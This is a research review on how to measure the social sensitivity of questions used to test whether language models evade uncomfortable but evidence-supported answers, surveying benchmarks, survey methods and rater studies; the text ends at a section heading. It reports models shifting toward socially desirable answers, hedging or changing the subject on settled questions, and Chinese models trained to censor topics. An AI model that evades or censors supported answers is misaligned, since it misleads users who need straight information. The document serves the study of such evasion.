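# Measuring how socially sensitive evaluation questions are with diverse rater panels

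## What makes a test question socially sensitive, and why not let its authors decide?

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them sets of questions and scoring the answers. Most of these tests measure knowledge or skill, but a few measure whether a model will state a conclusion that the evidence supports but that many people would rather not hear. An *evaluation item* is one question or prompt in such a test. *Evasion* is hedging, refusing or changing the subject when the evidence supports an answer. The *social sensitivity* of an item is how much the question, or a particular answer to it, makes people uncomfortable, offended or afraid of the social consequences of saying it.

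A test's authors usually decide which questions are uncomfortable, based on their own sense of what people find awkward. The alternative is to recruit a *rater panel*, a group of people with a known demographic and political make-up, and have them judge the questions. No published benchmark of uncomfortable empirical questions seems to have been built this way, so most of what is known about the method comes from neighbouring fields, chiefly survey research, psychology, educational testing and the labelling of offensive text.

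Some evidence supports the suspicion that models behave differently on awkward subjects. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) describes models that, much like people, shift toward socially preferred answers when they fill in questionnaires under evaluation. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models stood in for survey respondents. The models matched human answers fairly well on objective or politically neutral items, but less well on race, gender equality and identity politics. These findings don't establish that models evade sensitive questions, because personality inventories and opinion polls mostly have no correct answer for a model to avoid giving.

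### Evidence and discomfort

To show that a model evades, a researcher has to establish separately that the evidence supports the answer to an item and that people find the item uncomfortable. An *evidence rating*, which comes from experts or the literature, measures how well the answer is supported, not how uncomfortable the item is. An item can be high or low on each, which gives four combinations.

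| | People find it uncomfortable | People do not mind it |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supports an answer** | Are the children of first cousins more likely to have a serious genetic disorder? | Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? |
| **The evidence does not settle it** | Should abortion be legal? | Which breed of dog is the most cheerful? |

Only the cousin question tests evasion. The evidence for a raised risk is good, but the subject touches family, religion and ethnicity, and a model that replies with a paragraph on the diversity of marriage customs is evading the question. A hedged answer about boiling water would point to ignorance or a habit of hedging everything, so questions like it are useful for comparison. Evidence bears on parts of the abortion question but cannot settle it, so a balanced answer is reasonable. The dog question is harmless and tests nothing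 of interest here. No panel has rated these four questions, so their places in the columns are guesses. The guess about the cousin question could be wrong because, where cousin marriage is common, the subject may be routine in a clinic, or far more sensitive than a British or American author would suppose.

The two cells of the uncomfortable column are easy to confuse. In the experiments in *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models tended to give balanced replies on LGBT rights and abortion instead of a direct yes or no. Such replies are not necessarily evasive when the question is one of opinion. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) goes further and treats hedging on contested topics as good calibration. It expects a model to hedge at least 67% of the time, and looks for subjects on which the model states disputed claims flatly in more than 33% of its answers.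 The same cautious sentence can therefore be appropriate on a question of opinion but a fault on one that evidence settles, and researchers need an evidence rating to tell these questions apart.

Existing honesty tests do not fill the gap. MASK is a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that press a model to contradict what it knows, but a model can pass by evading the question. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that its evaluators count both honest answers and evasions as honest. By this measure, Meta's Code World Model scored around 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, but these scores don't show how many of the responses were straight answers.

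Researchers know how to check the answers to test questions against evidence. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) uses questions such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, takes the answers from Pew Research Center data, and treats gaps of less than five percentage points as rough equality. Population shares cannot settle whether anyone minds being asked such a question. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) comes closer to handling both accuracy and sensitivity. It uses 31 facts on eight topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which the researchers checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources, and presents each fact at up to four levels of intensity. The neutral item on Tiananmen Square concerns the deployment of troops against protesters in 1989, while the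 provocative one concerns the censorship of the subject since then. Such a scale separates how provocative an item is from whether it is true, but it does not show who would mind the item or how much.

### Who has decided so far

The nearest thing to a panel is *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), which reports what its team called the first large-scale human labelling of controversy in an existing public dataset. The team, mostly at Apple, began with 483,007 questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. GPT-3.5, a current model at the time, scored each question for controversy from 1 to 5. The team then sampled about a third of the questions that scored 4 or 5 and just over 1% of the rest. Five annotators from an in-house group labelled each of the resulting 29,201 questions.

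The annotators estimated how likely a question was to stir strong emotion in the general public of the "Western world", rather than reporting their own feelings. They also estimated how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions about it. The 2,281 questions that averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings counted as highly controversial. GPT-3.5 strongly influenced this result because it determined most of what the annotators saw. The annotators were also a narrow group to represent the Western world, since all were native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe, almost certainly Britain or Ireland.

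For a test of evasion, the larger problem is that Sun and colleagues classified questions by emotion and disagreement but not by the strength of the evidence. "Does God exist?" is their example of a question high on both. Whether vaccines cause autism could be grouped with it, even though experts agree on the answer and the dispute is among the public. Their scoring adds to the problem, because they treated it as desirable for a model to acknowledge a controversy and took the phrase "As an AI language model" as a sign that it had. When a question has a well-supported answer, that phrase is more likely to introduce an evasive response.

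Some of the most sensitive material may also be missing from the ratings. The team ran an automatic filter for harmful content, which flagged 11.4% of the sampled questions, and let annotators skip anything that made them uncomfortable. This treats annotators decently, but a study that measures discomfort then loses ratings where discomfort is highest.

In the same year, a Korean group let ordinary people decide more directly. *SQUARE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses the Collins dictionary's definition of a sensitive issue as one "likely to cause disagreement or make people angry or upset". With help from experts in social science and law, the group narrowed this to three kinds of question: those that elicit an opinion on a divisive issue, those to which a clear ethical norm applies, and those that call for a prediction. HyperCLOVA, a language model from the company NAVER, wrote questions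 from 18,566 titles gathered from popular news, daily lists of top issues and a government petition site. Then 258 crowd workers labelled the questions as sensitive or not, with three workers judging each question and the majority deciding its label.

However, the researchers had already limited what the workers could vote on. They wanted only subjective questions, so they used a filter model to remove objective ones before the workers saw them. This removed the cell of the table used to test evasion. The definition is also broad enough to include "Should you invest in Samsung?" Lee and colleagues also accepted indirect answers that were not completely evasive. For example, one acceptable reply to the question of whether school meals should be free is that the issue needs further discussion. The dataset suits its purpose of keeping a chatbot from giving careless offence, but it is poorly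 suited to measuring candour.

DeepMind researchers had used a more familiar method a year earlier. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) needed political questions on which reasonable, well-informed British people might disagree. They wrote 152 by hand and had the language model Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style. They read all the generated questions and removed about one in six, leaving 2,922. Their appendix lists seven grounds for exclusion. Most concern basic quality, such as nonsense, jargon and false presuppositions, but one covers questions that the researchers "felt" might provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, especially where discussion could unequally affect groups defined by race, religion, sex, disability or similar characteristics.

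That is a sound precaution for a study in which strangers read each other's opinions, but it means that the researchers relied on their own feelings to remove many of the questions that would be useful in an evasion test. Bakker and colleagues recruited a varied group of 3,211 participants in the UK, who rated their agreement with a plain statement of each question's position, and used those ratings to work out how divisive each question was. But the participants only saw questions that had passed the screening. They pressed the button for reporting harmful content nine times, each time by mistake, which is consistent with a rather mild set of questions.

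More recent work relies more on models and on topics chosen by other organisations. In *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, Yu, Choi and Kim (2025) collected news from the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch on 17 topics, including children's rights and refugees. They used a GPT model to write "socially sensitive" questions from the news, reduced near-duplicates by clustering, and translated the remaining questions into six languages. One question is about how Mozambique can deal with pregnant pupils leaving school. Yu and colleagues describe the topics as universally recognised, whatever the language. In effect, Human Rights Watch's editors chose the topics, and a model's output determined which aspects of them were treated as sensitive. Some of the questions may not be sensitive, because a question about how a government should respond to a problem can be serious without making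 anyone uncomfortable.

The large laboratories have taken their topics from politics. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), staff derived 100 topics from the platforms of the major US parties (immigration, energy independence) and from "culturally salient issues" such as gender roles and parenting. They wrote five versions of each topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative, for about 500 prompts. Using party platforms, which are public, is less arbitrary than listing topics from memory, but it may miss uncomfortable findings that neither party wants to discuss. OpenAI mentions no outside panel for choosing the cultural topics or labeling the wordings. It labels "Are young moms happy?" as the neutral question on the culture of motherhood, though young mothers might disagree.

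Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair made up of requests for help written from opposing sides. According to the accompanying technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the team started with 60 broad categories, such as police reform and abortion, and considered the topics politically salient in the United States today. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal evaluation might weight topics by current public opinion, but it had no such weights and counted every pair equally. The top four models scored between 94% and 97% on even-handedness, close enough that a different weighting could plausibly reorder them.

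Both evaluations are about fairness between sides, which is different from candour. Anthropic, for instance, has a grader look for hedging language and reports the result as a measure of how often a model acknowledges opposing perspectives. Acknowledging them is a virtue where legitimate views differ, but if the evidence is one-sided, it can be what an evasion test should detect.

Another approach is to select the questions that a model answers least accurately. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that their developers trained to censor subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers chose 12 topics and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each, 960 in total. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3 32B every question five times, had GPT-4.1 score the answers for accuracy, and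 kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, with at most ten per topic. They used ten of these for tuning and 90 for the test.

They built the answer key fairly carefully, though entirely with models. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 20 times, and a fact entered the key only if it appeared at least three times and a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts. Their only evidence that a question was uncomfortable was its topic and Qwen's behaviour, as they collected no human reactions. This is sensible for comparing methods of getting the truth out of a censored model, since such methods need falsehoods to work on. The set would be useless for measuring how evasive Qwen is in general, because they chose the questions that Qwen answered worst.

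In 2026, researchers were still picking questions by hand or having models write them. For *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers chose 30 prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects, including the events at Tiananmen Square, whose main facts are well established, and the unresolved origins of the coronavirus. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 2,000 questions on contested American issues and labelled each one left, right or neutral, following definitions in the researchers' prompt.

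### What authors miss

The people who write a test may share a country, a profession and a political outlook, and they will not think to write questions about topics that none of them finds awkward. No study seems to have compared the backgrounds of benchmark authors with the questions they choose. The closest evidence is a remark by Lee and colleagues. After the first round, they replaced their own starter examples with questions that crowd workers had labelled, in order "to remove the unwanted bias of authors".

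Surveys find that political and demographic groups disagree about which claims are offensive, so an author's own reaction represents one group at best. Insiders and the public may also see these matters differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers thought that the public probably perceives more bias in the models than they had measured. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. The public may be mistaken, or the laboratory's prompts and scoring may not capture things that people notice. Finding out which requires asking people, and the Stanford study shows that a politically mixed public can be asked. Its participants judged answers, however, and an evasion test needs similar judgements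 about the questions.

Even in good faith, authors can also choose items that favour the conclusion they expect, whether or not they believe models are cowardly. Casademunt and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of items drives results. They preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answers truthfully, and they note that they could easily have picked questions it always refuses, which would have made its honesty scores much worse even with the same model and topics.

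Developers have a stake in the results of these evaluations. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its political bias results, which showed its own model level with or ahead of competitors, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Anthropic published an update on this work in 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections. The company has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can check the scoring. They can also read the list of topics, but they have little to check it against without an outside measure of how sensitive or salient each topic is.

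### The case for authors

Still, authors usually decide for good reasons, the first of which is speed. Sun and colleagues put the annotation for DELPHI at more than 5,000 person-hours, which is roughly two minutes per judgement. Two researchers with a good model can draft and sort a thousand questions in an afternoon, and repeat the work when the news changes.

Authors also know the subject. This matters most when judging the evidence, since a layperson's opinion on whether cousin marriage raises genetic risk is weak evidence. It sometimes matters for discomfort as well. An American panel would probably be comfortable with a question about Tiananmen Square and give it a low score, yet the subject is among the most heavily censored in China. Casademunt and colleagues included it because they knew whose discomfort was at issue. A panel drawn from the wrong population would have rejected their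 best items.

Consistency may be the strongest argument for letting a test's authors decide. One team can apply a written definition the same way to every item, while raters disagree a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was about 0.35 for both of DELPHI's questions and 0.45 for the Korean labels of sensitivity. The grading of answers shows a similar pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

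Low agreement can come from noise, caused by inattention or vague instructions, or from real differences between people. Averaging reduces the noise. When Sun and colleagues compared pairs of Quora questions that differed only in wording, the average ratings for strong emotion were less than one point apart in 85% of cases. The real differences are something a measure of social sensitivity should record. If two authors agree because they went to the same university, their agreement conceals those differences. There is therefore a good case for having authors draft the questions and check the evidence, but a much weaker one for letting them decide on everyone else's behalf what is uncomfortable to hear.

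## What exactly should raters be asked?

Raters can interpret "How sensitive is this question?" in several ways. One might call a question sensitive because it makes her uncomfortable, and another because it would upset his neighbours, because it is rude to ask a stranger, or because an honest answer could get someone fired. Averaging their ratings mixes these meanings. The ambiguity is easier to see in translation, as in Russian, where academics have not coined a specific term for this property of a question, according to Anna Andreenkova of the Institute for Comparative Social Research in Moscow. The nearest adjectives mean roughly "delicate", "difficult to talk about", "uncomfortable" and "inconvenient", and each covers only one aspect of it.

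### Three kinds of sensitivity

Survey researchers have had to take the word apart because sensitive questions spoil their data. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed reporting errors on topics such as illicit drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour, and concluded that misreporting is quite common. Respondents edit what they report to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer, or repercussions from third parties. Tourangeau and Yan divide sensitivity into three components:

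- *Intrusiveness*: the question pries into something private, whatever the answer happens to be. Many people dislike stating their income even when it is an ordinary one.
- *Threat of disclosure*: the respondent fears that the answer will reach someone who could act on it, such as an employer or the police.
- *Social desirability*: the truthful answer would make the respondent look bad, usually because it admits to breaking a social norm.

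Researchers can study the sensitivity of a topic separately from the risk of disclosure. For *Risk of Disclosure, Perceptions of Risk, and Concerns about Privacy and Confidentiality*, Couper, Singer and colleagues (2008) showed each of 3,672 people eight survey descriptions and asked how likely they would be to take part. The descriptions varied the two as distinct factors.

All three components concern facts about the respondent, whereas a factual question put to a language model is about the world. Asking a model whether the children of first cousins have a higher risk of genetic disorders doesn't invade its privacy or risk disclosing its secrets. A reader who married a cousin may still find the question intrusive, and someone who repeats the answer at a family dinner may be criticized for it, but these are reactions of the audience. Social desirability applies best to factual questions,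 though the concern shifts from what a survey respondent has done to what someone says. A person who states an unwelcome finding looks bad for saying it, and the company behind a chatbot can look bad for the same reason.

The sensitivity of a personal question depends partly on who answers it. Tourangeau and Yan found that misreporting depends on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. A teetotaller, for example, has nothing to hide when asked what he spends on alcohol. A factual question has the same correct answer whoever replies, so its sensitivity varies mainly with who hears the answer. The raters should therefore resemble that audience.

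Raters also need to know whether they are judging the question or an answer to it. Many people would find the question "Did the Holocaust happen?" offensive, and the false answer far more so, but the true answer offends almost nobody. A model that gives the true answer plainly has therefore shown no particular candour. A test of evasion needs questions for which the *supported* answer is the uncomfortable one, and a single score for the question cannot identify them. DELPHI's annotators scored only questions, so their ratings of Quora posts don't show whether the supported answers are uncomfortable.

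### Two attempts to measure sensitivity directly

Survey designers, like benchmark authors, have mostly guessed which questions are sensitive. Robin Kaplan, a research statistician at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, complained that the field had no standard method for assessing perceived sensitivity and that researchers tended to rely on intuition without consulting respondents. In *Measuring Question Sensitivity*, Kaplan and Yu (2015) tried asking people. Participants read excerpts from fictional survey interviews online and took the perspective of either the respondent or the interviewer. Some read direct questions, while others read questions with *forgiving wording*, an opening remark that excuses an embarrassing answer in advance.

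The detailed questionnaire appears in Kaplan (2021), *Submission of Materials for the Measuring Sensitivity study*, a request for government clearance. It is dated 2021 but cites nothing later than 2013, and is probably the plan for the same experiment. Kaplan intended to recruit 909 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and have each of them read four of eight stories. In one story, an interviewer asks Sam, who has problems with alcohol, how much he usually spends on it each month. In the forgiving version, the interviewer first says that most people buy beer and wine for celebrations or to relax. In an "unforgiving" version, which Kaplan included to increase sensitivity, the interviewer says that most people are choosing to spend their money on their families instead.

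After each story, participants would rate how sensitive the character, or the interviewer, felt during the question, on a five-point scale from "not at all sensitive" to "extremely sensitive". They would then give a second rating with "personal" in place of "sensitive", and estimate how favourably most people would judge the character. At the end, they would rate how honest the characters had been, how likely the characters were to have wanted to skip questions, and how much the characters regretted taking part. Kaplan wanted this many ratings in order to find out which aspect of sensitivity each one captures.

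The plan also included an indirect measure. Participants would have to recall numbers from the stories, such as Sam's spending on beer in August, after counting backwards in sevens for thirty seconds. Kaplan thought larger errors might reveal discomfort that people would not admit to. The idea has some appeal for a panel because raters may well understate their discomfort, but Kaplan left open whether it would work.

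Kaplan and Yu found that people who took the respondent's perspective rated the questions as more sensitive than those who took the interviewer's, as one might expect, since asking an awkward question is usually easier than answering one. Kaplan had predicted that forgiving wording would lower the ratings, but it raised them, and more so for people imagining themselves as the interviewer. Perhaps the reassurance alerted participants to an embarrassment they would otherwise have missed. Empathy with the character and attitudes toward the topic also predicted the ratings, so these scores depend partly on who gives them.

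Given the wording result, a preamble such as "I know this is a touchy subject, but" could raise an item's score without any change in its content. Raters should therefore see exactly the words that the model will see, and the instructions should not describe the items as controversial. Given the perspective result, the instructions also have to specify whose reaction the raters are reporting.

A German project asked raters something more concrete, whether a survey question would cause other people to lie or misreport. The project, PaCo (short for panel conditioning), studies how taking the same survey repeatedly changes people's answers. According to ZPID, the Leibniz Institute for Psychology, PaCo's main study used two survey panels and varied how often people faced identical questions and how long they waited between rounds. The follow-up, *PaCo – Sensitivity Rating Survey* (Silber, Struminskaya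 and colleagues, 2024), had a new sample rate selected questions from the main study.

Asking raters whether people would lie when answering a question is useful because it asks about a behaviour. Raters don't have to decide what counts as sensitive or examine their own feelings, and researchers can in principle check the prediction. The wording needs some adjustment for factual items, because few people lie outright about whether cousin marriage carries a genetic risk. They are more likely to evade the question by changing the subject, so a closer equivalent would be to ask whether people who knew the answer would avoid giving it straight.

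The PaCo team had already found that it is hard to get people to answer on behalf of the public. Before fielding a related question, Lenzner, Nießen and colleagues (2020) of GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, tried it on ten people and then interviewed them about their answers. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how embarrassing it would be for a person to reveal certain things in public, such as looking at pornography very often or having once stolen something worth less than 50 euros. The team told them explicitly in the instructions that their personal judgement was not what mattered.

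Six of the ten distinguished their own view from the public's. One woman called the pornography admission rather embarrassing because the subject was still a bit of a taboo, but she would not have minded making it herself. A seventh started from her own feelings and noticed the mistake only when questioned. Two answered only for themselves and chose opposite ends of the scale, 1 and 7. The last thought most people would be embarrassed but chose 1 because society had become tolerant.

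Ten people are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, if even a tenth of a panel's raters report their own feelings when asked about the public's, and give extreme answers, they will distort the averages. Answers in the middle of the scale were also ambiguous. Two people chose 4 because they thought some people would be very embarrassed and others would not, but a 4 could also mean that everyone would be moderately embarrassed. Asking how many people out of a hundred would mind avoids this ambiguity.

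### Do the ratings predict anything?

Survey designers want to know whether the questions that raters call sensitive are the ones people give distorted answers to. PaCo could help answer this, because it has ratings from one sample and answers to the same questions from another. Silber and colleagues released the ratings with a codebook, and Koßmann, Kraemer and colleagues (2024) documented the fieldwork in a companion report, but the data release itself does not compare the ratings with misreporting. The main study recorded what people said, so showing that they misreported would require an independent record of the truth, such as the official registers that researchers use to check whether people voted.

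Skipped questions are easier to count than false answers. In *Designing Survey Questionnaires*, a World Bank handbook chapter, Lipinski, Rogger and Schuster examined skipped questions in surveys of public servants in Guatemala, Romania and the United States. Nearly 30% of answers were missing in some parts of these surveys, and up to 60% were missing for some individual questions. They started from two explanations in the survey literature, that people may be unable to answer a question because it is complex or unwilling to answer because it is sensitive. They coded every question for several aspects of complexity and sensitivity, then used regressions to see which aspects predicted missing answers.

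Officials showed only limited signs of skipping sensitive questions more often, and they did not avoid long questions or complicated syntax. The most robust predictor of skipping across the three countries was *unfamiliarity*, meaning that a question went beyond the respondent's immediate experience, for example by asking about practices across the organisation.

Sensitivity ratings may still be useful despite this finding. The researchers assigned the sensitivity codes themselves, so the result could equally be evidence against expert coding and for asking respondents. People who fear a question may also give a safe false answer instead of leaving it blank, and a count of blanks misses that. Public servants filling in a questionnaire at work are also an unusual group. But the finding does suggest that a panel could easily mistake unfamiliarity for sensitivity, because people who avoid a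 question or rate it oddly may not know much about it. Raters should therefore be able to answer "not sure", and it is worth asking how familiar they are with the subject.

These projects provide little evidence that sensitivity ratings predict distorted answers. This is a more serious problem for survey designers, who use the ratings to forecast misreporting, than for people testing whether models evade questions. In those tests, the ratings describe how people feel about each item, and the researchers measure whether models evade more on the items people mind. If the ratings were tuned to predict current models' evasions, the result would be circular.

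### One's own reaction or other people's

An *own-reaction rating* records how offensive or uncomfortable the rater finds an item, while a *predicted-reaction rating* records the rater's estimate of how others would react. Kaplan's questions about fictional characters and DELPHI's questions about the Western public both elicit predicted reactions. A small panel might be enough for predicted ratings, since each rater is asked about a whole population, but people may predict badly.

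Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected both kinds of rating from the same people. Their dataset, DIVE, pairs 1,000 images made by text-to-image models with the prompts that produced them. Their main results use 637 raters, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, who each judged about 50 pairs. For each pair, they answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", or chose "unsure".

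Raters scored harm to themselves lower on average than harm to others, and they chose "not at all harmful" much more often for themselves. Asking about others also narrowed most of the differences between groups. Each difference is the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

| Comparison | Own reaction | Predicted reaction of others |
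|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps are small to begin with, and those for gender and ethnicity shrink by more than half when people predict. This makes sense if everyone is trying to describe the same public. But a panel that made only predictions would hide much of the disagreement that a varied panel is recruited to capture.

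It is less clear whether the raters were wrong about others. In a balanced panel, the "others" are roughly the remaining raters, whose own scores were lower than the predictions. But "others" is vague, and a rater could reasonably take it to mean the people most likely to object and give a high score for that reason. For some analyses, Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes sense if the aim is to miss no potential harm. In a measure of sensitivity, however, an item could then score highly because raters imagined objections that hardly anyone had.

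Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023), in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, compared predictions of how people would react to scientific findings with the reactions people reported. In their first study, 983 American adults read short passages about six findings. Five came from real papers, including that women benefit more from male than from female mentors and that children with same-sex parents are no worse off than other children. The sixth was an invented result that described either liberals or conservatives as politically intolerant. Each passage was followed by about ten possible responses. Some were harmful (such as taking child sexual abuse less seriously), some were helpful (such as funding programmes for the group concerned), and others involved more research, a ban or doing nothing. A third of the participants stated whether they would support each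 response, and the rest predicted what percentage of American adults would.

Participants overestimated support for the harmful responses to all six findings. The error ranged from 0.56 standard deviations for the finding about same-sex parents to 0.97 for the finding of no racial discrimination in police shootings. Participants also underestimated support for the helpful responses. Their fears had some basis, since close to 30% of people did support some of the harmful responses.

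People in the first study might have hidden their own support for harmful policies, or exaggerated other people's to make a point. A second study, with 882 participants, therefore retested three of the findings with money at stake. People reporting their own views voted on whether the researchers should give $100 to each of several initiatives, which they did not know were fictitious. The people making predictions knew that the five most accurate would each receive a $100 gift card. They still overestimated support for the harmful initiatives, by 0.42 to 0.72 standard deviations. But a small chance of a gift card is a modest incentive, and Clark and colleagues concede that self-serving answers could still explain the results.

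These participants were predicting support for harmful actions, not offence. Someone could overestimate how many people would block conservatives from running for office and still guess accurately how many would find the underlying claim insulting. The study and DIVE both give reason to doubt predictions of offence, but neither is conclusive. A panel could settle the question cheaply by collecting both kinds of rating and comparing them.

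Clark and colleagues also asked participants how offensive, concerning and problematic they themselves found each finding, and combined the three answers into a score from 1 to 7. The averages ranged from 2.94 to 3.85, all below the midpoint of 4. The US Congress had condemned one of these findings, that child sexual abuse does not cause severe and lasting harm to every victim. Participants' own offence was almost unrelated to the harm they expected from others. Its correlations with overestimation of harm were between −0.04 and 0.10 in the first study and slightly negative in the second. Raters' own reactions and the reactions they predict in others therefore seem to be separate measurements, and one can't be used in place of the other.

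The researchers chose the findings on mentors and police shootings expecting them to concern liberals more, and those on Christianity and same-sex parents expecting them to concern conservatives more. Conservatives did find the latter two somewhat more offensive, but political outlook made no difference to how offensive people found the first two. The researchers were psychologists and sociologists who study this kind of reaction, yet they would have mislabelled two of the four items if they hadn't asked people.

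A panel study should therefore measure discomfort by asking raters to rate their own reactions. Their predictions of other people's reactions are still worth collecting as a second measure, since people often keep quiet because of what they think others feel, whether or not they are right. An item that few people mind but everyone expects others to mind would be interesting to put to a model, but it shouldn't count as one that offends people.

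### Why the same raters should not judge the evidence

There are two reasons not to ask the panel whether each answer is true, or even whether evidence could settle the question, though it would be convenient. Raters lack the expertise, and taking offence seems to affect their judgement.

*Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 7,040 participants in total. Participants read research abstracts that were identical except for the conclusion. One abstract described a survey of 1,278 people who had read scientific findings that supported or contradicted their politics. In one version, liberals were much less willing than conservatives to update their beliefs on unwelcome evidence, and in the other, conservatives were much less willing than liberals. If a reader thinks the research makes sense in only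 one version, the conclusion must be responsible.

Across the five experiments, morally offended participants were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible and to deny that data could answer the question. They also endorsed complaints that are hard to reconcile, for instance that the findings were both preposterous and old news, or that the researchers were both unintelligent and crafty manipulators. The team calls these defences "cognitive chicanery".

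In the first experiment, with 397 people and three abstracts, offence correlated only weakly with finding an abstract confusing (0.09 and 0.10 for two abstracts, and slightly below zero for the third, on diversity programmes). It correlated much more strongly, between 0.63 and 0.70 on all three, with denying that the question was empirical, for example by agreeing that the issue was too complex to address with research. Causation could run either way, since someone who already thinks a question is meaningless may resent seeing it studied. The stronger evidence comes from randomly assigning participants to different conclusions, although in this first experiment swapping the sexes in an abstract on mentorship had a clear overall effect only on offence.

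Denying that a question is empirical would also do the most damage in a rater panel. If researchers asked the panel which items evidence can settle, and dropped those that many raters called unanswerable, they would be most likely to drop the most offensive items. The test would then lose the questions it needs while appearing more rigorous.

Offence ratings also don't show whether a claim is true. Journals have retracted two of the five real papers used in *Harm Hypervigilance*, those on mentors and on police shootings. Participants gave these two papers average offence scores of 3.47 and 3.55, which fall between the scores for the papers that have not been retracted, and nothing else in the panel's reactions distinguished them. An evaluation question based on either retracted paper would penalise a model for being properly cautious.

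The evidence rating should therefore come from people outside the panel who have the relevant expertise and do not see the panel's scores. Experts can have the same bias. In a survey of psychology professors, those who most wanted to discourage research on certain taboo conclusions also tended to believe that the conclusions were false. One precaution, modeled on the matched abstracts, would be to have experts judge the methods of the key studies before they learn the results.

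### A rating form for one item

The form below applies these points to a deliberately mild question that no panel has rated. Raters start by reporting their own reactions to the question and then to each possible answer.

*Someone types this question to a chatbot: "Do taller people earn more than shorter people, on average?" Please do not try to work out which answer is correct. We only want to know how you react.*

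1. Before today, how much had you read or thought about this subject? (0 = nothing, 4 = a great deal)
2. How uncomfortable does the question itself make you? (0 = not at all, 1 = slightly, 2 = moderately, 3 = very, 4 = extremely, or "not sure")
3. Now imagine that the chatbot gives each of these answers. Please rate every one, using the scale from question 2.

| Possible answer | How offensive do you find it? | If you believed it, how reluctant would you be to say it to a group of acquaintances? |
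|---|---|---|
| Taller people earn more. | 0 1 2 3 4 / not sure | 0 1 2 3 4 / not sure |
| Shorter people earn more. | 0 1 2 3 4 / not sure | 0 1 2 3 4 / not sure |
| They earn about the same. | 0 1 2 3 4 / not sure | 0 1 2 3 4 / not sure |

The predictions go on a separate page.

*Now think of 100 adults chosen at random from your country. Please answer for them, even if your own reaction is different.*

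4. How many of them would find the question at least moderately uncomfortable?
5. How many would find each answer at least moderately offensive?

| Possible answer | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Taller people earn more. | ___ |
| Shorter people earn more. | ___ |
| They earn about the same. | ___ |

The form covers discomfort, offence and fear of social costs separately, but raters may not always distinguish them. In the cognitive chicanery experiment with three abstracts, people gave such similar answers about whether results were offensive, harmful and unfair that the researchers combined them into a single score. If raters in a pilot answer the offence and reluctance questions as similarly, one of the two columns can be dropped. Without the words "if you believed it", some people would report being reluctant to state a harmless claim merely because they think it is false.

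Asking raters for a number out of 100 makes their predictions checkable. If they expect 40 people in 100 to find an answer at least moderately offensive, and only 15% of a representative panel give it a 2 or more, the prediction was 25 points too high. Some raters will let their own reaction influence their prediction, as two of the ten people in the German pretest did. A large panel could therefore give the two pages to different people, as Clark and colleagues did. The answers should appear in random order, with no hint about which one the evidence supports.

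Twelve responses per item is a lot to ask. DIVE's raters took an average of 37 minutes to rate about 50 images and earned $22.50. At perhaps two minutes an item, a rater completing both pages could rate around 20 items in the same time. How to combine the responses into a sensitivity score is a separate decision, but researchers who collect only a single number for "sensitivity" cannot recover the other responses from it.

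## Which claims do people find offensive, and do political and demographic groups agree?

Psychologists have come closest to compiling a list of uncomfortable empirical claims and having people rate them, though the raters were other psychologists. Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also led the experiments on offended readers, had heard from many professors who worried about self-censorship in the field, according to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds*. To find out how common the worry was, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, collected a list of taboo conclusions and then asked professors about each one.

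### Ten claims that psychologists hesitate to discuss

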